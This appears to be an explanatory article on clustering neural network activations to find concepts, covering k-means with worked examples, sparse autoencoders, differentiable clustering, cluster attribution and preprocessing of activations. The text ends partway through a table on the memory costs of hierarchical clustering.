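# Differentiable clustering of neural network activations for finding concepts

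## What clustering hidden activations means

Clustering hidden activations is a technique for studying what a neural network has learned. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each input, groups similar recordings, and looks at what the inputs in each group have in common. If one group holds mostly city names and another mostly past-tense verbs, the network probably separates these things internally, even though its training data had no such labels. The groups are candidates for *concepts*, which are properties that people can recognise and that the network represents and may use.

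Activations can be clustered after training, as ordinary data analysis, or the clustering can be part of a network that is still learning. Clustering inside the network needs to be *differentiable*, so that the training signal can pass through it. Whether interpreting networks by their concepts requires efficient differentiable clustering depends on how well the simpler clustering after training works.

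### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights) and usually applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output list for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word), is an *activation*. Each entry is the output of one neuron, so a layer with 512 neurons turns each token into a point in 512-dimensional space. Activations are similar if their points are close together under a chosen measure of distance.

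Most current language models are transformers, and researchers often collect a transformer's activations from its *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of a token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately, both read from the stream through a linear map and add their results back into it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because every layer reaches the stream through linear maps, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single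 coordinate to have a meaning. Rotation preserves the distances between points, which is a modest argument for looking at whole vectors.

Training reduces a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The *gradient* lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working back from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule to multiply the derivatives of successive operations. If an operation has a derivative of zero, it contributes nothing to the gradient of the weights before it.

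### K-means, with one iteration by hand

K-means is the standard starting point for clustering, and more elaborate methods often begin from its output. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, for instance, ran it on four million activations before fitting a more detailed model. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, $K$. The method then looks for an assignment $c(i)$ of each activation $x_i$ to a cluster, and a centroid $\mu_k$ for each cluster, that make the total squared distance small:

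$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Every activation belongs to exactly one cluster, which makes this a *hard assignment*. Starting from some initial centroids, the method alternates two steps:

1. Assignment: keep the centroids fixed and put each activation in the cluster whose centroid is nearest.
2. Update: keep the assignments fixed and move each centroid to the mean of its members.

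Neither step can increase $J$. The assignment step picks the smallest available distance for every point, and the mean is the location with the least total squared distance to a set of points.

Take six points in the plane, $K = 2$, and initial centroids placed on points A and C. The assignment step gives:

| Point | Coordinates | Squared distance to (1, 1) | Squared distance to (4, 2) | Cluster |
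|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| C | (4, 2) | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| D | (7, 6) | 61 | 25 | 2 |
| E | (8, 8) | 98 | 52 | 2 |
| F | (9, 4) | 73 | 29 | 2 |

The smaller distances add up to $J = 110$. The update step completes the iteration by moving the first centroid to the mean of A and B, which is (1, 2), and the second to the mean of C, D, E and F, which is (7, 5). With the new centroids, $J$ falls to 36.

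The next iteration corrects the poor start by moving point C to the other cluster, since C now lies at squared distance 9 from (1, 2) and 18 from (7, 5). The centroids move to (2, 2) and (8, 6), $J$ drops to 18, and a further assignment step changes nothing, so the method stops. Neither step can improve the final grouping, but such a grouping need not be the best overall, and a different start can lead to a worse one. The method also returns $K$ clusters for any data with at least $K$ distinct points, even if the data has no natural groups. A tiny movement of C would normally leave it in the same cluster, so the gradient through the assignment is zero, which is a problem for any network that has to learn through it.

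### Why nearby activations might share a meaning

The later layers of a network compute its output from the activations of the earlier ones. They are mostly continuous functions, so two activations that are very close together lead to nearly the same output. A simple way for a network to give the same response to two inputs is therefore to map them to nearby activations. It could also do this in other ways, so whether networks actually group inputs like this is an empirical question.

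The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman published the classic experiment in 1990. He used a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time along with a copy of its own hidden activation from the previous step. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs and joined them into an unbroken stream of 27,354 words. Each word entered the network as a vector of zeros except for a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so the input for "woman" was no more similar to the input for "girl" than to the input for "smash". The network's only task was to predict the next word. After six passes through the stream, its outputs came close to the true probabilities of the possible next words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.916 (1 means the vectors point the same way).

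Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and recorded the 150-number hidden activation at every word. He averaged the activations for each of the 29 words and applied hierarchical clustering, which puts the most similar vectors on neighbouring branches of a tree and joins the branches into larger groups. Verbs and nouns formed the two main branches. The verbs divided into those that require a direct object, those that never take one and those that can do either. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Food and breakable objects had their own branches. The network learned these categories only from regularities in the stream, such as which nouns came before "chase" or "smash".

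Tony Plate pointed out to Elman a problem with averaging each word's activations. A hidden activation depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words, so their averages could look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman also clustered all 27,354 activations individually. He reported the same tree, with no occurrence of any word in another word's branch. In another test, he replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", without further training. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. The network had learned nothing about "zog" itself, so its position must have come largely from context. This is impressive generalisation, but it also shows how strongly the preceding words influence the activations, which was Plate's concern.

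The structure that clustering finds may also come from the training data rather than the network. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* compared ways of clustering the hidden units of such networks. Many different measures gave similar groups, which appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences. A table of which words follow which might therefore yield much the same tree without any network. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* provides better evidence that the groups are relevant to the network's task. In that study, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained the same architecture on strings from a finite-state grammar, a small set of rules that fixes which symbols may come next at each point. The network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly. Cluster analysis showed that its hidden activations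 encoded information about the whole path through the grammar so far, where that information mattered for prediction.

Large language models show similar grouping. Shafran and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which activations clustered by meaning and left much of the space empty. In their own work on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, some regions held a single word, such as "in", across varying contexts, and others held a broad theme, such as films or emotions. When they raised the number of regions to 32,000, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow while Llama's stayed mostly broad. Nearby activations can therefore share a word in one model and a topic in another.

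### Regions and directions

Clustering assumes that a concept is a *region*: an area of activation space in which every point counts as an instance. Psychologists had this idea before machine learning did. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, take it from Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that natural concepts occupy convex regions of human mental space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. K-means always produces regions of this shape. A point $x$ lies closer to $\mu_1$ than to $\mu_2$ when

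$$2(\mu_2 - \mu_1)\cdot x < \lVert\mu_2\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_1\rVert^2,$$

which describes one side of a flat boundary, and a cluster is the overlap of several such half-spaces. In the worked example the final boundary is the line $3a + 2b = 23$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates.

Tětková and colleagues tested whether real concepts form convex regions. They took pairs of activations that a network assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them and ran those points through the remaining layers. The convexity score was the share of points that the network still assigned to that class. A second score followed paths through neighbouring data points, to allow for curved regions. They found approximate convexity in models of images, audio, text, human movement and medical images, and fine-tuning generally increased it. Part of this result is automatic,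 because a standard classification head makes the last layer's regions convex whatever the network has learned. The classes also came from human labels, so the study supports the view that known concepts occupy compact regions but doesn't show whether an unsupervised method would find them.

In the rival picture, a concept is a *direction*. An activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present, and the length of each vector gives the strength of its concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the well-known example from word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" roughly equals the vector for "queen". The region picture would put an angry review of a French film in one cluster, whereas the direction picture gives it separate components for anger, France and film, each with its own strength.

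Neither picture fits every concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, distinguishes the weak claim that some concepts are directions from the strong claim that all of them are. The weak claim has good support, but some experiments have refuted the strong claim for some models. *Capsule Lens* (2026) lists other shapes that researchers have reported, including circles for the days of the week and the months, and polytopes for categories.

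Regions also depend more than directions do on how distance is measured. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that applying an invertible linear map to a word embedding and undoing it in the weights that follow gives an identical model. The map sends directions to directions and keeps convex regions convex. But a map that stretches one axis can change which centroid is nearest, so k-means may return different clusters for two models that compute the same thing.

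### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A layer has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but it can represent more concepts than that if their directions overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*. Consider three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each representing a concept. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If the first two are present together, each at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts come out at half strength. Superposition therefore works as long as concepts are *sparse*, meaning each is rarely present.

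Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed small networks learning such arrangements. They trained a network to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the concepts became less frequent, it stored more of them, with some interference between them. This is direct evidence for toy networks, but the researchers say it is unclear how far it applies to real ones.

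A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an encoder computes a strength for each direction, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + W_d\, f(x)$$

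The columns of $W_d$ are the directions, each of length one, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on eight billion activations from a 512-neuron layer. The reconstruction is never exact, and in large models the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million directions. When researchers inserted its output into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

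K-means also represents each activation using a learned list of vectors, but it switches on exactly one entry, always at strength one. Using only one entry at a time does not guarantee that each entry has a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training for prediction therefore favours the neuron with the mixed meaning, even though the model has no superposition.

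### What concept-level interpretation asks for

An older approach to interpretation labels single neurons. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and no useful label covers all of these. Another approach, the saliency map, highlights the parts of the input that most affected the output. Highlighting "bank" shows that the word mattered, but not whether the network represented a lender or the side of a river.

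*From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes the concept activation vector, a direction in a whole layer's activations that represents a chosen concept. To find the direction for stripes, a researcher collects activations for images with and without stripes, trains a linear classifier to tell them apart, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The researcher has to choose the concept and supply examples in advance. Clustering requires neither, so it can find a distinction that nobody was looking for, which researchers name afterwards. By Sharkey and colleagues' definitions, this makes clustering a form of reverse engineering, which breaks a network into parts before describing them, whereas "concept-based interpretability" starts from a list of human concepts and searches for them in the network.

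Bricken and colleagues require more of a useful decomposition than readable names, and their requirements also apply to clusters. People should be able to describe which inputs put an activation in a given cluster and predict how moving an activation into or out of it would change the output. That change should agree with the description. Together, the clusters should account for a substantial part of what the layer does. The groups in Elman's tree have clear descriptions, but he recorded the hidden activations without altering them, so the tree offers no direct evidence of how moving an activation to another group would affect the network's next prediction.

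## When gradients must pass through the clustering

The demand that clusters should account for what a layer does leads to an argument for differentiable clustering. It has four premises:

1. People need discrete units to interpret a network.
2. These units are groups of activations.
3. The groups must be fitted to what the network computes.
4. Fitting them at the scale of a modern network requires gradients that pass through the grouping.

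If all four premises hold, interpreting a network by its concepts requires efficient differentiable clustering. This argument is a reconstruction. Individual researchers have stated versions of the first three premises, mostly weaker ones, and the fourth links those to the conclusion.

Tamkin (2023), in *Codebook Features*, attributes part of the difficulty of understanding networks to their dense, continuous hidden states. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, go further and argue that people reason in discrete categories, which SAEs suit badly because a concept often splits across many directions and a researcher then has to choose thresholds or combine them. This is inconvenient, but it doesn't show that interpretation needs discrete units. For example, anger in a film review comes in degrees, and a direction whose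 strength follows the degree is easy enough to read.

Garg and colleagues also treat each concept as a vector that represents a cluster of related token activations. *Cluster Paths* (2025) rests on the similar hypothesis that a network processes two inputs through the same intermediate concepts if they fall into the same clusters at every layer. Tamkin's method, however, rewrites each hidden state as a sum of several vectors from a learned list. These units are discrete, but they aren't clusters of activations, because one activation can contain several of them. Someone can therefore accept that the units must be discrete without accepting that they are clusters.

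The research note *Deep Clustering* comes closest to a published argument for fitting the groups to the network. It seeks an unsupervised way to map activations to structure that people can understand, and warns that k-means makes assumptions about the shape of the data that may be wrong. It proposes using a second network to find the structure, because that network's bias towards simple solutions may resemble that of the network under study. Garg and colleagues fit their groups more directly. They replace each activation from one layer with a vector from a learned list (a *codebook*), and train a decoder to predict the activations four layers higher. The decoder also receives a lightly transformed copy of the original activations, so the codebook does not have to encode all the information.

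But groups can match a network's computation without being trained to do so. A researcher can form them by ordinary clustering and test them afterwards, as Garg and colleagues did with their baseline. In each sentence, they found the token that most influenced the model's prediction and removed the direction of its codebook vector from the activation that represents the sentence. The more this lowered a classifier's accuracy, the more the direction mattered. When they repeated the test with centroids from ordinary clustering, accuracy fell further than it had with the codebook vectors in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Training on the later layers helped in most cases, but it wasn't necessary for finding directions that matter.

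The remaining claim is that the fitting requires gradients through the grouping. To judge it, we need to know which gradients k-means lacks.

### What has a gradient and what does not

With every activation in the cluster of its nearest centroid, the k-means loss $J$ has a gradient with respect to the centroids. If cluster $k$ has $n_k$ members with mean $\bar{x}_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \mu_k} = 2 n_k (\mu_k - \bar{x}_k).$$

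The formula fails only if some activation is exactly the same distance from two centroids. The positions where this happens have zero volume in the space of possible positions, so the gradient exists almost everywhere.

One could therefore train the centroids by gradient descent, but there is little reason to. In the first iteration of the worked example above, a learning rate of 1/8 takes the centroid at (4, 2), which has four members, exactly to their mean at (7, 5). The centroid at (1, 1), which has two members, moves only halfway to their mean at (1, 2). With clusters of 10,000 and 10 activations, a rate that takes the large cluster's centroid to its mean would move the small cluster's centroid only a thousandth of the way. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) describes this problem and points out that moving each centroid straight to its mean avoids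 it and requires no learning rate.

The loss also has a gradient with respect to the activations:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = 2\,(x_i - \mu_{c(i)}).$$

The chain rule carries this gradient back into the weights of the network that produced $x_i$, and a training step pulls each activation towards its own centroid. A network can thus learn to produce tighter clusters even though the assignments are hard. The assignment contributes nothing to the gradient, which is correct almost everywhere, since a tiny movement doesn't change which centroid is nearest. *Deep clustering with concrete k-means* (2019) describes the non-differentiability of the assignment as the key challenge for learning clusters and representations together, which is too strong for the k-means loss itself. However, a hard assignment gives no pull from the second-nearest centroid, even when it is almost as close as the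 nearest.

The real difficulty arises with a loss that depends on an activation only through its cluster label, such as the error of a later layer that receives the label and nothing else. Suppose that $x$ belongs to cluster $c$ and there is no tie. For every rival cluster $k$, define the margin

$$h_k(x) = \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2.$$

The nearest-centroid rule makes all these margins positive. Moving $x$ by a small vector $\delta$ gives

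$$h_k(x + \delta) = h_k(x) + 2(\mu_c - \mu_k)\cdot\delta,$$

which stays positive in every direction as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert < \frac{h_k(x)}{2\,\lVert\mu_c - \mu_k\rVert} \quad \text{for every } k \neq c.$$

Within that radius the label is constant, so the later loss is constant and all its derivatives are zero. In the finished example, point C at (4, 2) has squared distances of 4 and 32 to the two centroids, which gives a margin of 28. The centroids are about 7.2 apart, so the radius is about 1.9, and moving C by less than that does not change the later loss. If C crosses the boundary, the loss jumps and has no derivative there. Small movements of the centroids also leave the label unchanged, so the gradient of the later loss with respect to the centroids is zero too.

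If the clustering step passes on the chosen centroid instead of the activation, the centroid gets a gradient, because moving it changes what the later layers receive. The activation still gets none, because moving it slightly does not change which centroid is passed on. A loss that reaches the earlier layers only through the clustering step therefore cannot train them.

### Frozen models and learned encoders

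A frozen model's weights don't change, so clustering its activations requires no gradients. *Cluster Paths* runs the training data through a trained network, clusters the activations of each layer and stores the centroids. It can then describe any input by the sequence of its nearest clusters, one per layer, such as 2→5→1.

In *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) apply the same idea within images. They take activations from several depths of a frozen vision network, stretch each layer's output to the same resolution and rescale its values. At each position in the image, they join the values from all the layers into one vector, then run k-means on these vectors. The clusters divide the image into segments that the network processes similarly. With a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a segment matched a labelled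 object in 68.7% of the images in one test set, compared with 45.2% for the same network with random weights. A larger transformer trained on ImageNet reached only 44.1%. In the small network, at least, the clusters reflected what training had changed, even though they were not fitted using gradients.

Size is not an obvious obstacle to k-means either. Shafran and colleagues ran it on millions of activations, and *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* describes using repeated k-means to divide the activations of a seven-billion-parameter language model into 2,048 clusters.

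Gradients do become necessary when a researcher wants to learn a new representation together with its clusters. An encoder, which is a network that maps each input to a new vector, then has weights to train. *Differentiable Deep Clustering with Cluster Size Constraints* (2019) describes the usual loss as a sum of two parts,

$$L = \ell_r + \lambda\,\ell_c,$$

where $\ell_c$ rewards tight clusters, $\ell_r$ keeps the representation informative and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The encoder could otherwise map every input to the same point, which makes the k-means loss zero and the clusters useless. Even halving all the vectors and centroids divides the loss by four without improving the grouping. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* gives the same warning: the k-means loss cannot stand alone when the representation is also learning.

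The encoder's gradients do not have to pass through the assignment step. One well-known method, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2018, never attempts it. As the note *Deep Clustering* explains, the method repeats a loop:

1. Run the data through the encoder.
2. Cluster the resulting vectors and treat each cluster's number as a label.
3. Train the encoder to predict these labels.

The labels are fixed targets during training, as human annotations would be, so gradients don't need to pass through the clustering that produced them. The loop can start because even an untrained network preserves some structure. The note cites a classifier that reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%, using the last convolutional layer of a network with random weights. The first clusters are mostly noise, but they have enough structure for training to build on.

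Another method, the Deep Clustering Network, keeps the k-means loss and alternates between updating the encoder and updating the clusters. *Deep k-Means* (2018) replaces the hard assignments with soft ones, so that each activation has a weight for every cluster. It then trains the encoder and the centroids together by gradient descent. A single parameter, called the temperature in most later versions, controls how close the weights are to a hard choice. *Differentiable Deep Clustering with Cluster Size Constraints* credits this approach with the best clustering results of its time. The older methods also learned an encoder and clusters, so differentiating through the assignment is one option among several.

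*K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* adds that a differentiable version of k-means can represent only the groupings that k-means can. The benefit of differentiability is computational. If k-means misses a curved or irregular concept because the boundaries between clusters are flat, a differentiable version will miss it too unless the encoder also changes the space.

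The encoder's ability to change the space is also a risk for interpretation, because training it to produce tight clusters can push together activations that the original network keeps apart. The resulting groups may look cleaner than groups of raw activations but reveal more about the encoder than about the network under study. Anyone using this method has to check the groups against the original network's behavior, as with ordinary clusters.

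### Training a network to use discrete units

A researcher may also want the network itself to compute with discrete units. Tamkin fine-tunes a network with a bottleneck at each layer that replaces the hidden state with the sum of a few codebook vectors. The training loss is computed after these bottlenecks, but many of the weights that have to adapt come before them. The true gradient for those weights is zero along any path through a nearest-vector choice, for the reason derived above, so ordinary backpropagation cannot train the network through the bottlenecks.

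The straight-through estimator replaces the missing gradient by treating the discrete step as though it had passed its input on unchanged. Soft assignments avoid the discrete step during training. In *Differentiable Clustering with Perturbed Spanning Forests*, Stewart, Bach and colleagues use random perturbations to obtain gradients for a different kind of clustering, which links points into trees. Their stated purpose is to make clustering one component of a system that is trained as a whole. Such joint training is the strongest case for differentiable clustering, but it only requires a usable training signal for the parts of the system before the discrete step. The straight-through estimator provides that signal without making the clustering differentiable.

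Even here, the clusters don't need gradient updates. Garg and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a separate network on its activations, with a codebook as the bottleneck. They train the encoder and decoder by gradient descent, but update each codebook vector using a running average of the vectors assigned to it, because gradient updates can oscillate when the assignments are discrete. This is essentially the update step of k-means, spread over many batches of data.

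Tamkin's approach also produces a new network by fine-tuning the original with bottlenecks, and the codes describe the new network. This suits someone building a model that people should be able to read. But to understand a model already in use, an investigator would still have to show that the original computes in a similar way, and the gradients through the codebook don't help with that.

### Tracing an assignment back to the input

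A researcher who finds an interesting cluster may want to know why a particular image belongs to it. One way to find out is *attribution*, which divides the credit for an output among the input's features, such as its pixels. Many attribution methods rely on gradients, but the gradient of a cluster label is zero. This looks like another reason to make the clustering differentiable from the start.

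Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, showed that it isn't. They rewrite a finished clustering as a small neural network that makes exactly the same assignments. For k-means and a chosen cluster $c$, the network has two layers:

$$h_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k, \qquad f_c = \min_{k \neq c} h_k,$$

$$w_k = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k), \qquad b_k = \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

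It assigns $x$ to cluster $c$ if $f_c$ is positive. This works because each $h_k$ is the margin over rival cluster $k$ derived above, written as a linear function of $x$, and the smallest margin is positive exactly when $\mu_c$ is the nearest centroid. All the weights come directly from the centroids, so they need no training. In the first version of the paper, Kauffmann and colleagues used a smooth minimum in the second layer, which extends the construction to soft assignments.

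For point C in the worked example, $w = (-12, -8)$ and $b = 92$, so $f_c = -48 - 16 + 92 = 28$, the margin found earlier. The cluster label depends only on the sign of this score, so it stays the same when the point moves slightly. The score does change, and its gradient is $2(\mu_c - \mu_k)$ almost everywhere, where $k$ is the nearest rival. We can therefore get a useful gradient from a clustering that was trained without gradients.

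Kauffmann and colleagues could have used this gradient directly, but they found that a method called layer-wise relevance propagation generally gave better explanations. It starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. The score is first shared among the rival clusters:

$$R_k = \frac{e^{-\beta h_k}}{\sum_{j \neq c} e^{-\beta h_j}}\, f_c.$$

The nearest rival receives the largest share, and $\beta$ sets how unequal the shares are. The method then divides each rival's share among the coordinates of $x$:

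$$R_i = \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{(x_i - m_{ik})\, w_{ik}}{\sum_j (x_j - m_{jk})\, w_{jk}}\, R_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the midpoint between $\mu_c$ and $\mu_k$. The results add up to $f_c$. In the example there is one rival and the midpoint is (5, 4), so the coordinates of C receive $(-1)(-12) = 12$ and $(-2)(-8) = 16$. The second coordinate did slightly more than the first to put C in its cluster. With two clusters, these numbers are also the Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which one could change the midpoint's coordinates to those of $x$.

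If the clustered vectors are activations of a deep network, the backward pass continues through that network to the input. Kauffmann and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16, an image classifier with five blocks of convolutional layers. They grouped the activations at different positions in a painting of dogs playing poker into eight clusters and traced each cluster back to the pixels. In the third block, the clusters corresponded to the green background, the texture of the fur and edges at various angles. In the fifth, there were clusters for the dogs, a lamp and a picture on the wall.

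The researchers also measured how well the explanations matched the clusterings. Starting from an empty input, they added features in order of the relevance the explanation assigned them and recorded how early the input joined its cluster, on a scale from 0 to 100. For VGG-16 with ten clusters, their method scored 77.9 and a random order scored 50.5. With a thousand clusters and a version of the network trained without labels, their method scored 23.4, barely above the random order's 23.0. The researchers report that changing one setting made it the best method again. The test compares the explanation with the clustering, so even a perfect score would not show that the network uses the cluster.

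The second-best method with ten clusters, which scored 75.3, used no gradients. It removed one feature at a time and checked the effect on the assignment. This requires a separate run for every feature, whereas relevance propagation needs only one forward and one backward pass. For high-dimensional inputs, that efficiency is a good reason to express the clustering as a network, but this can be done after the clustering is finished. *XAI Beyond Classification* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) had instead built k-means as a differentiable network from the start. That design has other advantages, such as clustering data as they arrive.

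The exact rewriting works for k-means and some close relatives. Hierarchical and density-based clustering have no centroids to turn into weights. For these methods, Kauffmann and colleagues suggest fitting a more flexible version of k-means to the finished clusters and explaining the fitted model instead, though the explanation is only as reliable as the fit.

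## Ordinary clustering as the baseline

The standard methods for clustering a frozen model's activations, such as k-means, are decades old. A differentiable method is worth its extra complexity only if it finds better groups than they do or uses less compute. The comparison is fair only if the researcher prepares the activations well, because poor preparation can make k-means look much worse than it is.

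### Preparing the activations

The best layer to cluster depends on the concepts of interest. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) clusters the activations of BERT, an early transformer, before and after fine-tuning it to label parts of speech. Fine-tuning greatly increased the number of clusters that matched those labels, mostly in the upper layers. A quick way to compare layers is to pick one activation, list its nearest neighbours at each layer and read the inputs that produced them. The informal post *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* does this with a small transformer that adds four-digit numbers. It reports separate steps for adding digits and for handling the carry, but gives no measurements.

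The researcher also has to decide what counts as one activation. A language model produces one per token. A convolutional layer in an image network produces a grid of values for every unit, and the grid changes if the same animal appears in a different part of the image. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, therefore suggest summarizing each grid before clustering. The maximum is the strongest response anywhere in the image, while the mean reflects how much of the feature is present. Adding the standard deviation helps distinguish one strong response from many weak ones.

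A few coordinates can also dominate every distance. Suppose two activations in a 768-dimensional layer differ by 1 in 767 coordinates and by 300 in the last one. The first 767 coordinates add 767 to the squared distance and the last one adds 90,000, which is 99% of the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined the middle layers of ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the single direction in which the activations vary most. The cause is *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at only a few token positions. Models use these values to control where attention goes, but the values carry little information about a token's meaning.

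Delisle and Tan studied SAEs rather than clusters, but k-means also minimises squared error, so the same arithmetic applies to it. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained share of the total is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

When $w$ is close to 1, the last term contributes little. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. K-means could likewise reach a very low loss by dividing the activations into slices along one direction.

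Several remedies are cheap:

- *Dropping the first token.* In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%.
- *Dropping extreme activations.* For one public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, removing activations more than 5, 10 or 20 times as long as the median cost about 0.8% of the data at the layers tested. It almost closed the gap between the error in total and the error outside the dominant direction.
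- *Choosing another layer.* In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction held more than 93% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer.
- *Removing the dominant direction.* The researcher subtracts each activation's component along it before clustering.
- *Whitening.* This rescales the principal directions to have roughly equal variance. For SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39%, about as much as removing that direction did. It also enlarges directions in which the activations barely vary, and these may be mostly noise.

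Bäuerle and colleagues use a simpler rescaling, dividing each unit by its largest absolute value in the data. Zero stays at zero, so it still means that a feature is absent. This makes sense for the individual neurons of an image network. It is harder to justify for a transformer's residual stream, because the axes have no special status and a single massive activation would shrink its coordinate to nearly zero for all the other tokens.

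Centring, which subtracts a typical activation from all of them, doesn't change Euclidean distances but greatly changes cosine similarities. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) notes that residual-stream activations share a large offset from the origin, so any two of them point in nearly the same direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after we subtract their mean, (10, 0), it is −1. The mean is sensitive to outliers. If one token in 128 has an activation a hundred times as long as the rest, it moves the mean by almost 0.8 of an ordinary activation's length, which is another reason to deal with extreme tokens before centring.

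Many researchers also divide each centred activation by its length. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one,

$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v),$$

so Euclidean and cosine distance then give the same nearest neighbours. The real choice is whether to keep the lengths. Normalising stops long activations from dominating, but if length reflects how strongly a concept is present, that information is lost. It also doesn't help when the same few coordinates are large in every activation, since they then dominate the cosine as well.

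### Three classical algorithms and their costs

Hierarchical clustering, which Elman used for his tree of words, starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Ward's version chooses the merge that adds least to the k-means loss $J$. For clusters with $n_a$ and $n_b$ members and centroids $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, the increase is

$$\Delta J = \frac{n_a n_b}{n_a + n_b}\,\lVert \mu_a - \mu_b\rVert^2.$$

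In the earlier six-point example, the first merge joins A and B and increases the loss by 2. The next joins D and E and adds 2.5. C then joins A and B, adding 6, and F joins D and E, adding 7.5. These increases add up to 18, the loss that k-means reached with the same two clusters. The final merge would add 78, a clear sign that the two groups are separate. The researcher can stop merging at any level, so a single tree provides a clustering for every number of clusters.

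The usual implementation stores the distance between every pair of activations. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and each distance takes four bytes in single precision:

| Activations | Pairs | Memory for the distances | Memory for the activations (768 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 20 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 2,000 GB | 3 GB |

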